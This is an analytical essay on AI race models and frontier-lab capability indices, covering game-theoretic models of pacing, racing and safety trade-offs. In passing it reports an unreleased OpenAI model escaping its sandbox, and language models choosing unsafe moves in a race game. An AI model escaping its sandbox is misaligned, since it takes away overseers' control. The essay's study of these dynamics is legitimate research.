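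The present index is at least neutral between the progress rules. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit uses only benchmark results and assumes nothing about release dates, organisations or compute. An index that assumed a smooth trend would have hidden the jumps a modeller is looking for. The fit also gives a range of plausible values for each score, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, notes that Epoch can now compare models directly. For this purpose, the probability that one model is better than another is more useful than a ranking.

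Some choices in the fit still matter, including the treatment of perfect scores, which Tim H (2026) highlighted in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Epoch lowers these scores to 99.9 per cent before fitting. On a fairly steep benchmark, an expected score of 99.9 per cent puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 per cent puts it 22 points above. This choice probably matters most for the leading models, since they earn the most perfect scores.

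Which company leads can depend on the index used. 박 (2026), in *구글 '제미나이4 카본', 프런티어 AI 1위…오픈AI·앤트로픽 제쳐*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October in the index run by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. Google had not led that index for eight months. On the ECI five days earlier, Google's best model, the older Gemini 4 Argon, was three points behind the leader.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering.

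The measured gap between countries also depends on the index. scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index's weighting. scaling01's extrapolation has Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on that index, but never on the ECI.

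### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public scores are dated from a model's release, but its developer may have had the model for months by then. Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimated the model's ECI score at 161, while the best public model in February scored 156. Anthropic may therefore have been about four months ahead of the public frontier when public scores put it behind OpenAI. But scaling01 cautions that the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic announced, and outsiders don't know what unreleased models OpenAI had by then.

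When a company releases a model it has held back, the jump in performance can look like a breakthrough. Anthropic's best public score rose by 4.8 points in the 12 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. But scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview. If so, Anthropic had made much of that gain months earlier.

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google gave to partners on 30 September 2026, raised Google's score nine points above its level in early September. Since February, Google's new Gemini models on the index had all been Flash models, its smaller and cheaper line. At least part of the jump probably came from returning to a larger model.

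The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported in November 2026 that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. October's tie between the two companies could therefore hide a large lead for either one. If they release less of their best work, the public record will increasingly reflect their release policies instead of their progress.

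### Copying and faster-growing budgets

A breakthrough may give only a short lead, because rivals can copy it. In September 2024, o1-mini beat the record by 6.6 points, equal to 13 months of progress at the pace of earlier models. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, passed o1-mini's score with R1 after a little over four months, Anthropic after about five and a half, and Google after six and a half. OpenAI stayed in front during that time partly because it had released o1. A modeller who judged the size of the advance by how quickly rivals matched it would have estimated a third to a half of the real value.

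One way to copy is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has traced distillation attempts to Chinese labs, and that measured progress has been faster in China than in the United States since about autumn 2025. It is unclear how much distillation contributed to this. Followers can also see which directions have worked, and the fastest Chinese labs may just be the ones whose risky bets succeeded.

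Copying should shrink gaps towards zero, whereas independent luck would tend to widen them over time. At the end of 2024, Anthropic was 8.4 points behind OpenAI and Google was 7.5 behind. Six months later the gaps were 4.5 and 1.7. Google was about eight points behind the frontier again in mid-2026, and three behind in October. This pattern looks more like copying than independent luck, although release dates could explain part of it.

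Unequal growth in compute can also change the leader, even if luck plays no part. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's. Leaving out Mythos Preview, scaling01 found that Anthropic's scores were rising by 18.1 points a year and OpenAI's by 14.3. At those rates, Anthropic would close a 3.5-point gap in 11 months and then pull further and further ahead, so the lead would change once instead of repeatedly. The record since June 2026 is too short, and the scores too close, to tell which pattern is occurring.

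### Data that would separate the explanations

Adding the date each model finished training would improve the record most. Plotting labs A and B by that date instead of release date would put their scores on a single line, and the swaps would disappear. The date employees first had access to each model, which is known for Mythos Preview, would also help, because a lab can use a model for its own research before releasing it.

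Regular internal scores on a fixed set of tests would show whether a lab's progress comes in steps. A breakthrough should appear as a rise in scores that the lab's compute doesn't explain. Fixed tests would also avoid the revisions that removed Google's lead.

Compute figures for each firm, including the compute used for experiments, would help separate a lead gained by spending more on compute from one gained through better methods. The public figures are poor. Epoch AI marks its estimates for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. If they are right, Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5 and still scored about three points lower. Better methods could explain this, but so could an error in either compute estimate.

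To measure copying, an analyst would also need to know when each lab first used a method and whether the lab learned about it from a rival. Papers and staff moves give some clues, but labs rarely publish their training recipes.

METR's work inside Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator can get at least some of this information. Data from one lab could show whether that lab's progress was steady, but to find out how long leads last, an evaluator would need comparable data from at least two rivals for the same months.

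## AI race models in which progress is steady

Several economists have recently modelled the AI race on the assumption that progress is steady, so a firm that works at a given speed knows how far it will get. The random event in these models is usually a disaster that would hurt every firm. That risk gives firms a reason to slow down, which they don't have in the patent models, so economists often use the steady-progress models to study whether firms will slow down rather than which firm will win.

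### A race against safety research

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to pace the frontier, which means slowing development so that safety research can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh finished that month, examines whether profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

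Each firm's capability $A_i$ is the sum of the speeds it has chosen, and only the disaster is random. Firm $i$'s profit at any moment is

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

so it grows at rate $\alpha$ with the firm's own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. The level of safety research rises at a fixed speed $g$ below one, and in the simplest version the hazard of disaster is $\lambda$ while the more capable firm is above that level and zero otherwise.

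Suppose both firms are exactly at the safety level and discount the future at rate $r$. Per unit of current profit, pacing together forever is worth $P$ and racing together forever is worth $R$:

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{1}{r + \lambda - (\alpha-\beta)}$$

Pacing is at least as good as racing for both firms if $\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth in its own profit and still faces all of the rival's progress. For a firm slightly ahead, slowing down alone is worthwhile only if $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$.

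In an example with invented numbers, each month's worth of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 6 per cent and lowers its rival's by 4 per cent. A firm that does safety research progresses at half speed. If both firms slow to that speed, each loses 3 per cent a month because of its own slower progress and gains 2 per cent because of its rival's, a net loss of 1 per cent. If only one firm slows, it loses the full 3 per cent.

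If the hazard is below 1 per cent a month, racing is therefore the only equilibrium of the two. A firm can always secure the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace would hold. Above 3 per cent, only pacing is an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. Between 1 and 3 per cent, both are equilibria. At a hazard of 2 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, for example, two firms that expect each other to race will race, even though pacing is worth 50 months of current profit and racing only 33.

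If the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, the same cutoffs apply to an average that the paper calls the effective hazard. Pacing becomes more attractive when safety research is faster, the danger is greater or the firms are more patient. Threats don't lower the first cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a threat to race forever can sustain permanent pacing only where pacing already beats racing for both firms.

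### The leader's choice to wait

The pacing equilibrium must also include strategies for when one firm is ahead. The follower always races to catch up. The leader may race until it is some chosen distance above the safety level, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. That distance can be zero, so that the leader pauses immediately, or infinite, so that it never pauses.

With the numbers above and a hazard of 2 per cent, a leader at the safety level slows down if it is less than about 14 months ahead. The follower then gains half a month on it each month, so a 14-month lead would take more than two years to disappear. If the lead is longer, the wait is not worth it, and the leader races forever.

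Two evenly matched firms that have already passed the safety level pause if they are less than about eight months above it. Beyond that, pausing would mean standing still for more than 16 months, exposed to the hazard the whole time, so they do better by racing on. A promise to pace is therefore easiest to keep before the firms have gone far beyond the safety level.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

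In Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden models, a firm that breaks a pacing agreement gains a lead of $L(1-g)$ during the delay $L$ before deployment and keeps that lead once its rival starts racing too.

Whether this temptation is strong enough to prevent pacing depends on the hazard. With the same invented numbers, pacing survives a delay of up to 29 months if the hazard is 2 per cent a month, but only five months if it is 1.2 per cent. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay. The paper suggests that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal models.

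The calculation assumes that a model earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is deployed. The unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in August 2026 is a reason to doubt that models are harmless before deployment. If internal models are already dangerous, cheating is less attractive than the paper implies, because the firm faces the danger before it earns anything.

The paper doesn't consider breakthroughs, but we can infer their effect from its equations. Suppose both firms are pacing at the safety level when one makes a sudden advance. At a 2 per cent hazard, that firm would pause and let its rival catch up only if the jump was worth less than about four and a half months of progress. After a larger jump it would race forever, so a single breakthrough could end an agreement that both firms had kept. A rival might also mistake a lucky jump for cheating, which can't happen when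 capability depends only on speed.

### How far the frontier goes

Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had given firms a harsher choice. Each of the two firms advances at full speed until it stops, and it can't start again. Progress is again certain, and only the disaster is random. The risk of disaster comes from developing new technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped, though they continue to earn profits.

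When each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, the frontier ends up between two limits. Let $\pi(a,b)$ be the profit of a firm at level $a$ whose rival is at level $b$. The lower limit is the first level $t$ at which a firm with a rival stuck at zero would stop:

$$\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a,0)}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=t} \le \lambda(t)$$

The upper limit replaces the rival's zero with $t$, so the firms are level. At this limit, a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stay put. Neither goes further, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see that it has stopped and have no reason to continue.

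In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a market whose value grows with their technology, while the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of progress and rises. The limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 units, and the chance of disaster by the time the frontier reaches them is 44 and 78 per cent respectively. Without this competition for shares, if the firms split the market evenly whatever they did, both limits would be about 1.0 units and the chance of disaster would be 22 per cent.

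The upper limit weakens when a firm learns late that its rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In the paper's example with a constant hazard, this requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time, while the expected time to disaster in a race is one unit. Even slow monitoring rules out an endless race in that example, because stopping together secures a safe profit forever. Each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so both overshoot the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

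Faster news can also do harm if firms doubt each other. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. With an average delay of three units, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop immediately. With a delay of one unit there is no such equilibrium, because a firm loses little by racing on until it learns whether the rival has stopped. With a delay of half a unit, a firm can again stop first without losing too much, since a willing rival will follow quickly.

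Fudenberg and Koh point out that the upper limit no longer holds if firms can restart. Here too, the effect of breakthroughs is an inference. A jump could take a firm past the limit before it could stop. In the market-share example, a jump of one unit from just below the upper limit would by itself carry a 62 per cent chance of disaster. Firms that knew such jumps were possible would probably want to stop earlier.

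### Buying progress with compute

Gan models three labs that buy progress with compute. Capability $F$ runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human experts in every field. It advances according to

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}$$

where $K$ is the lab's compute and $x$ is the share it spends on capability research. The square root means that four times the research compute only doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and $\phi$ rises tenfold between the two milestones because better AI speeds up research. If a lab takes 18 months with half its compute on research, the time $T$ for any other constant share is given by

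$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\,\bigl(2^{18/12} - 1\bigr)$$

Halving the research share to 25 per cent delays arrival only from 18 to 22.1 months. The initial pace falls by 29 per cent rather than by half, and the lab reaches the later stages with more compute than it would have had at 50 per cent.

This is also why a large slowdown requires an extreme cut. The common rule that would stretch the period to 69 months limits research to 0.06 per cent of compute. By the end, compute has grown nearly 3,000-fold, so that share is more than the lab's entire compute at the start. The rule's effect therefore depends on compute growing for nearly six years at a rate that chip production isn't currently matching.

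Each lab's safety knowledge grows over time, so a month of delay usually lowers the total hazard. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, which is the monthly discount rate. A lab racing on its own delays only if the month removes at least 8.3 percentage points, because it counts only a third of the hazard it adds and because delay lowers its chance of winning the market.

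### How much noise is in the prize

That chance of winning is the other place where luck enters. With certain arrival dates, a prize for the first lab would always go to the fastest. Gan instead splits the chances smoothly:

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T_m}}$$

Here $T_n$ is lab $n$'s arrival date and $\kappa$ is how much an early arrival matters. The formula is an assumption about the market, in which, for example, customers may switch to a later model. In the classic memoryless model, a lab's chance of winning also depends on its effort relative to its rivals', but the formula in that model follows from random discovery.

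Gan takes the 18-month period under racing, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed and the number of companies as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Gan then assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research and, instead of measuring $\kappa$, picks the value that makes this an equilibrium, 0.075 a month.

| Value of $\kappa$ | Chance of winning with a one-year head start | Research share | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
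|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 33% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the fitted value | 44% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Fitted value | 55% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the fitted value | 75% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

How hard the labs race depends heavily on $\kappa$. If the first lab to arrive always won but arrival dates were uncertain, each date would need a standard deviation of about 17 months, almost as long as the whole period, to give the same odds as the fitted $\kappa$. With half that uncertainty, the labs would spend as much on research as the model allows. By comparison, the scatter in Anthropic's past releases equals about seven weeks of progress, though errors over a year or two could be much larger.

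The 69-month figure does not depend on $\kappa$, because a common rule keeps the labs level and nobody can win the prize by being early. The explanation of why labs race so hard depends on the assumed noise, but the estimate of how far they would slow down under a common rule does not.

Other inputs do change that estimate. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75, the best common research share rises to 0.72 per cent, and the formula above gives a period of about 48 months. If the period at full speed lasts 36 months rather than 18, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the period is 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is still 47 per cent.

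The racing results are more sensitive to the assumptions. With $\kappa$ held at its fitted value, two labs take about 28 months and four take 15. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, no value of $\kappa$ makes labs choose the 50 per cent share, so the method can't reproduce the race it starts from.

In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, and each bears in full the danger that its research adds to, so they all slow to the coordinated pace. If only one lab slows to the 0.06 per cent share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all the labs slow.

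Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out random breakthrough dates. If it included them, luck in research would produce some of the noise that $\kappa$ now stands for, and a modeller could estimate that part from data. Breakthroughs would probably also add danger, because a lab would reach a given capability after fewer months of safety research.

In an earlier model, from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), firms also buy safety with compute. Each firm divides its spending between performance, which makes it more competitive, and safety, which makes disaster less likely. When the firms are alike, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer only if performance scales faster than safety. The firms choose once, so the model can't show how long a lead lasts. It also seems to follow that a breakthrough that needed little compute would weaken any policy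 that works through chip prices.

### Gaps that close and gaps that grow

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two competing blocs of countries. In this model, a lead can grow without either bloc working harder, because a bloc with better AI uses it more widely, learns from that use, and earns more to invest in hardware.

Let $q$ be the gap in the quality of the blocs' AI and $d$ the gap in how widely they use it, both in logarithms. When hardware is plentiful and any temporary head start has ended,

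$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -mq + bd \qquad\qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = kq - nd$$

Imitation and similar forces erode the gap in technology at rate $m$ and the gap in use at rate $n$. Wider use improves the technology at rate $b$, and better technology widens its use at rate $k$. If $m$ and $n$ are positive, the gaps close when $mn > bk$ and grow without limit when $mn < bk$. If better AI speeds up its own improvement enough to make $m$ negative, the gaps grow regardless.

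Suppose both gaps erode at 20 per cent a year and the leader starts with a twofold advantage in each. If the feedback parameters $b$ and $k$ are both 0.1, the advantages shrink to about 1.4-fold in seven years. If both are 0.3, the advantages grow to about fourfold in the same time.

A hardware shortage limits how widely the leader can use its AI, so the gap between leader and follower grows more slowly. But if the leader puts enough of its extra income into chips and data centres, the shortage holds back the follower more and the gap can still grow.

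Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. Once the parameters were drawn, each simulation followed a fixed path. The gap was the kind that closes in about a fifth of the simulations, and lengthening the head start from three months to two years hardly changed that share. With fast investment, however, the longer head start raised from 46 to 62 per cent the share of simulations in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

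These frequencies reflect the chosen ranges more than real-world likelihoods. The rate at which the technology gap compounds was drawn from between −0.3 and 0.5 a year, so the gap was self-reinforcing from the start in five of every eight draws. Those draws produced 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps. Sytsma reached the top of the range partly by assuming that a quarter of the speed-up from automated AI research would stay with the leader instead of spreading. Evidence on how quickly rivals copy the leader would be more useful here than more simulations.

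The gap can grow without limit partly because the equations are linear. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, the gap would instead settle at a very large but finite size.

The definition of a decisive advantage excludes large outside shocks, and the model has no breakthroughs. In the growing example, the equations imply that the follower could take the leader's position if its technology suddenly improved more than fourfold, which would also make up for the gap in use. Seven years later, the improvement would have to be more than 16-fold. When gaps are self-reinforcing, an early breakthrough could therefore decide the outcome, while a late one of the same size would only delay it.

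### Effort and leads compared

| Model | How hard firms race | How long a lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | At full speed, or at the speed of safety research | Forever if both race; until the follower catches up if the leader waits |
| *Racing to Ruin* | At full speed until they stop | No lead while both race; a permanent one for a firm that stops later |
| Gan | Half of compute on research, by assumption | Equal labs arrive together |
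| Sytsma | Not a choice in the model | Shrinks or grows, depending on feedback |

Even with steady progress, these models differ on what happens to a lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader may choose to give up its lead because it values avoiding disaster more than the extra profit. In Sytsma's model, the same lead might grow for decades because leaders never choose to wait.

Unlike the patent race models with steady progress, none of these models predicts that the follower quits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pay nothing to develop and keep earning when they are behind. In Gan's calibration, the labs' existing businesses are together worth as much as the prize. These assumptions fit the AI companies that have stayed in the race while behind, but they also mean that the models can't be used to predict when a lab would run out of money.

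The models also differ on whether more danger slows a race. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models, it does. But in an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the danger remains after the firms stop, and a uniformly higher hazard then makes them race for longer because they have less future profit to protect. In Gan's model, the danger ends when the labs finish, so concentrating the same risk in a shorter period makes them race harder to reach the end of it. A modeller who expects fear of disaster to restrain AI firms therefore has to specify whether the firms could escape the danger by stopping, by finishing, or not at all.

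## AI race models in which progress is random or hidden

In the steady models, a firm knows how far a month of work will take it and usually how far its rival has got. In other models of the AI race, either progress is random or the rival's position is hidden. Most of these models are used to study how much safety a firm gives up to win, which depends on how much it expects luck to matter and what it can see.

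### Racing with capabilities drawn at random

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability $c$ at random, with every value between 0 and $\mu$ equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The payoffs are

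$$u_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if team } i\text{'s own AI works} \\ 1-e & \text{if a rival's AI works} \\ 0 & \text{if there is a disaster} \end{cases}$$

where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Chance decides where the teams start and whether the winner's AI works. It plays no part in the race itself, since the highest score always wins.

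Suppose there are two teams, with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, and the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the chance rises to 42 per cent.

Suppose team A's capability is 1.5 and team B's is 1.2. If A knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If A can also see B's, it knows that B could win by cutting its precautions unless A's score, which is its capability minus its safety level, is at least 1.2. A therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70 per cent. If B's capability were only 0.4, A could see that it would win even with full safety. Knowing a rival's capability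 therefore makes an unequal race safer and a close one more dangerous, and in this example the added danger outweighs the added safety on average.

With less enmity and less variation in capability, the first effect can be larger. If $e$ and $\mu$ are both 0.5, the formulas give a 67 per cent chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when they are private. The teams also choose their safety levels only once, so a team can't use secrecy to cheat on an agreement, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

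### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the outcome. Their players are two states, and the one with the higher score $k$ is only more likely to win:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The parameter $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. When $m$ is zero, each state is equally likely to win, and as $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time if $m$ is 2, and 73 per cent if $m$ is 10.

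When enmity is 1 and capabilities are public, the equations imply that each state chooses

$$s_i = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1}{m(1-P_i)}\right)$$

Two equally capable states therefore choose full safety if $m$ is 2. If $m$ is 4, they accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and if it is 10, an 80 per cent chance. Between equals, a state gains less by cutting safety when luck matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that when states don't know their rival's capability, greater decisiveness always raises the risk, unless the risk is zero. For states that do know it, the researchers proved only that a fully decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck.

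Luck also changes the effect of information. In their main example, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones if $m$ is above about 6, and safer if it is below. Public information is most dangerous when the states are nearly level, which is also when luck most reduces the reward for cutting safety. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that fear they are behind, and these states respond less to a small increase in luck.

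The historical evidence for this is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive by 1942, as estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed became more precise. But that amount was the same for every country, so not knowing it made it harder to predict when a bomb would be built, though not necessarily who would build one first.

### A follower that deploys too early

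*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models progress as random. Two states each start a period at one of three levels of knowledge, which both can see, and have a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the third level, deployment is safe and always works. Below that level, deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster for both sides.

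Suppose the leader is at level two and the follower at level one, and learning is very slow. The follower has only the weak version, which gives it a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster at each attempt. The leader understands that version better, so its chances with it are 19 per cent for winning and 1 per cent for disaster. If losing is 80 per cent as bad as a disaster, the follower deploys, and the race ends in disaster about 28 per cent of the time. If losing is only 40 per cent as bad, the follower holds back, and the chance of disaster falls to about 5 per cent.

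If the follower in the first case caught up, it would use the weak version as safely as the leader, and the chance of disaster would fall from 28 to 5 per cent. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues' model implies when capabilities are public. The results differ because the follower here gains safety as well as power by catching up. Stafford and colleagues show that a close race is safer only if enmity is high and the follower's weak version has a good enough chance of working. Otherwise the follower waits while it is behind, and catching up would give it a reason to deploy.

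Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the follower holds back, and above 20 per cent, the leader waits too. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make disaster more likely overall.

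The follower in Liu's model takes the risky route for a similar reason, but its gamble can't hurt the leader. Here the follower can cause a disaster that harms the leader, so the leader may deploy sooner to end the race before that happens.

### Why nobody waits

Waiting is usually valuable when an investment is uncertain and irreversible, because a firm can learn more before it commits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) examines how the value of waiting changes when a rival could act first.

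Two players can each deploy a general AI at any time. Its value $V$ changes at random, and the chance $\pi$ that it is safe rises with the time spent on safety research. The first to deploy pays a cost $I$, and the game ends. If the AI is unsafe, both players lose $D$. If the second player gets nothing from a safe AI, the payoffs are

$$\text{First} = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad\qquad \text{Second} = -(1-\pi)D$$

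The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever $\pi V$ is greater than $I$, however large $D$ is.

Suppose $V$ stays at 5, $D$ is 10, $I$ is 1, and safety research takes a year to raise $\pi$ to 50 per cent. A player with no rival would wait at least 23 months, until $\pi$ reached 73 per cent, because the expected payoff from deploying is negative before then. Suppose instead that two players both plan to deploy after 30 months. Each would do better by deploying a day earlier and taking the whole prize. Since each knows this about the other, each has to deploy earlier still. This continues until going first is no better than going second, just before month four, when the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If $D$ were 100, a lone player would wait at least 57 months, but the two rivals would still deploy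 before month four.

The randomness in $V$ doesn't affect this result. Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment, so neither threshold depends on volatility. The randomness that matters is in the outcome, and it affects both players equally.

The argument holds only if there is a date at which a player would deploy even without a rival. If research could never raise $\pi$ above 70 per cent in this example, deploying first would always lose money, and two players who expected each other to wait could wait forever. Waiting also regains some of its value if the leader can see its lead. If monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for three months, the leader could spend those months on safety. But Tan warns that a follower may rush out an unsafe AI if it learns that the leader is nearly ready to deploy, and suggests sharing the prize to prevent this. After a year of research in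 the example, the second player would have to receive about 45 per cent of the prize for the first to wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together.

### Fixed steps and a random finish

The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Domingos and Han, know that a safe choice always moves them 1.0 steps forward and an unsafe one 1.5. They don't know when the race will end. It has a 20 per cent chance of stopping after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. When it ends, the player in front wins 100 points, or the two share them if they are level.

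An unsafe choice also earns more in each round: 2.4 points rather than 1 against a safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. But a winner can lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of its choices that were unsafe multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Each player would expect 59 points if both always chose safe, and 27 if both always chose unsafe with a 60 per cent cap.

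The random finish gives a player who is behind a chance to catch up. If the players knew that the next round was the last, a player a full step behind would already have lost, because a round can close the gap by only half a step. With a random finish after round five, that player has an 80 per cent chance of getting the two rounds it needs to draw level and a 64 per cent chance of getting the three it needs to pass, if the leader keeps choosing safe. Because no player knows which round will be the last, the leader can't tell how long it must stay in front, and no player can save one unsafe move for the final round.

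People chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. Domingos and Han expected fewer unsafe choices with a 90 per cent cap than with a 60 per cent cap, but found no significant difference. At its main setting, their evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread, predicts that unsafe choices fall from 98 per cent with the lower cap to 2 per cent with the higher one.

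The rival's last move affected players' choices more than the cap did. When the players were level and a player had just chosen safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that the player would choose unsafe next by about 80 per cent. Domingos and Han found both this effect and the effect of falling behind in exploratory analyses, after their original hypotheses had failed. The effect of falling behind may have a simpler explanation than fear. Only winners can suffer the setback, so a player who expects to lose can take the higher payoff from choosing unsafe without risk.

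Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five.

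These figures are weak evidence about how AI systems would behave in a real race. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk rather than avoided it raised its unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

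### Does luck calm a race or keep more firms in it?

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports the view that luck makes a race less intense by making a small advantage less useful. Gan's model of AI labs also supports this view. In its main calibration, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. But both models fix the number of competitors. Where firms can leave, luck can keep a follower in the race, as in Liu's model and in Fudenberg and colleagues' two-stage race.

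Both effects appear if states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can quit the race. Suppose enmity is 1, capabilities are public and the leader is 0.5 ahead. Staying in the race reduces a state's payoff by 0.1, while winning with a safe technology is worth 1. If the follower leaves, the leader has no reason to cut safety.

| Decisiveness $m$ | Chance of disaster if both must race | Follower's expected payoff before costs | Chance of disaster if the follower can quit |
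|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (little luck) | 59% | 0.01 | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.13 | 40% |
| 2 (much luck) | 8% | 0.28 | 8% |

If both states must race, each increase in luck in the table lowers the chance of disaster, although with no luck the chance would be 50 per cent, somewhat lower than with a little. If the follower can quit, moving from little luck to a moderate amount makes the race much more dangerous, because the follower now stays. Still more luck makes it safer again, because both states are already racing and neither gains much by cutting safety.

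The two answers differ because they concern different decisions. A firm choosing its level of safety considers how much a little more speed would improve its chance of winning, and luck usually makes that improvement smaller. But luck also raises a trailing firm's overall chance of winning, which the firm considers when deciding whether to stay in the race.

It also matters whether a firm has to take a risk to get lucky. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, even a fully safe follower might win by luck. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower can win immediately only by deploying something it doesn't fully understand, so a better chance of success makes it more willing to deploy. This kind of luck can make a race more dangerous even if the number of competitors stays the same.

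More randomness in progress should have the strongest effect on staying in the race for AI companies that are close to quitting. A lab whose sales cover its research costs would stay anyway, so more randomness mainly reduces its reward for cutting safety. A lab with no revenue depends on investors who think it might overtake the leaders, and they have less reason to fund it if the best-resourced firm nearly always wins.
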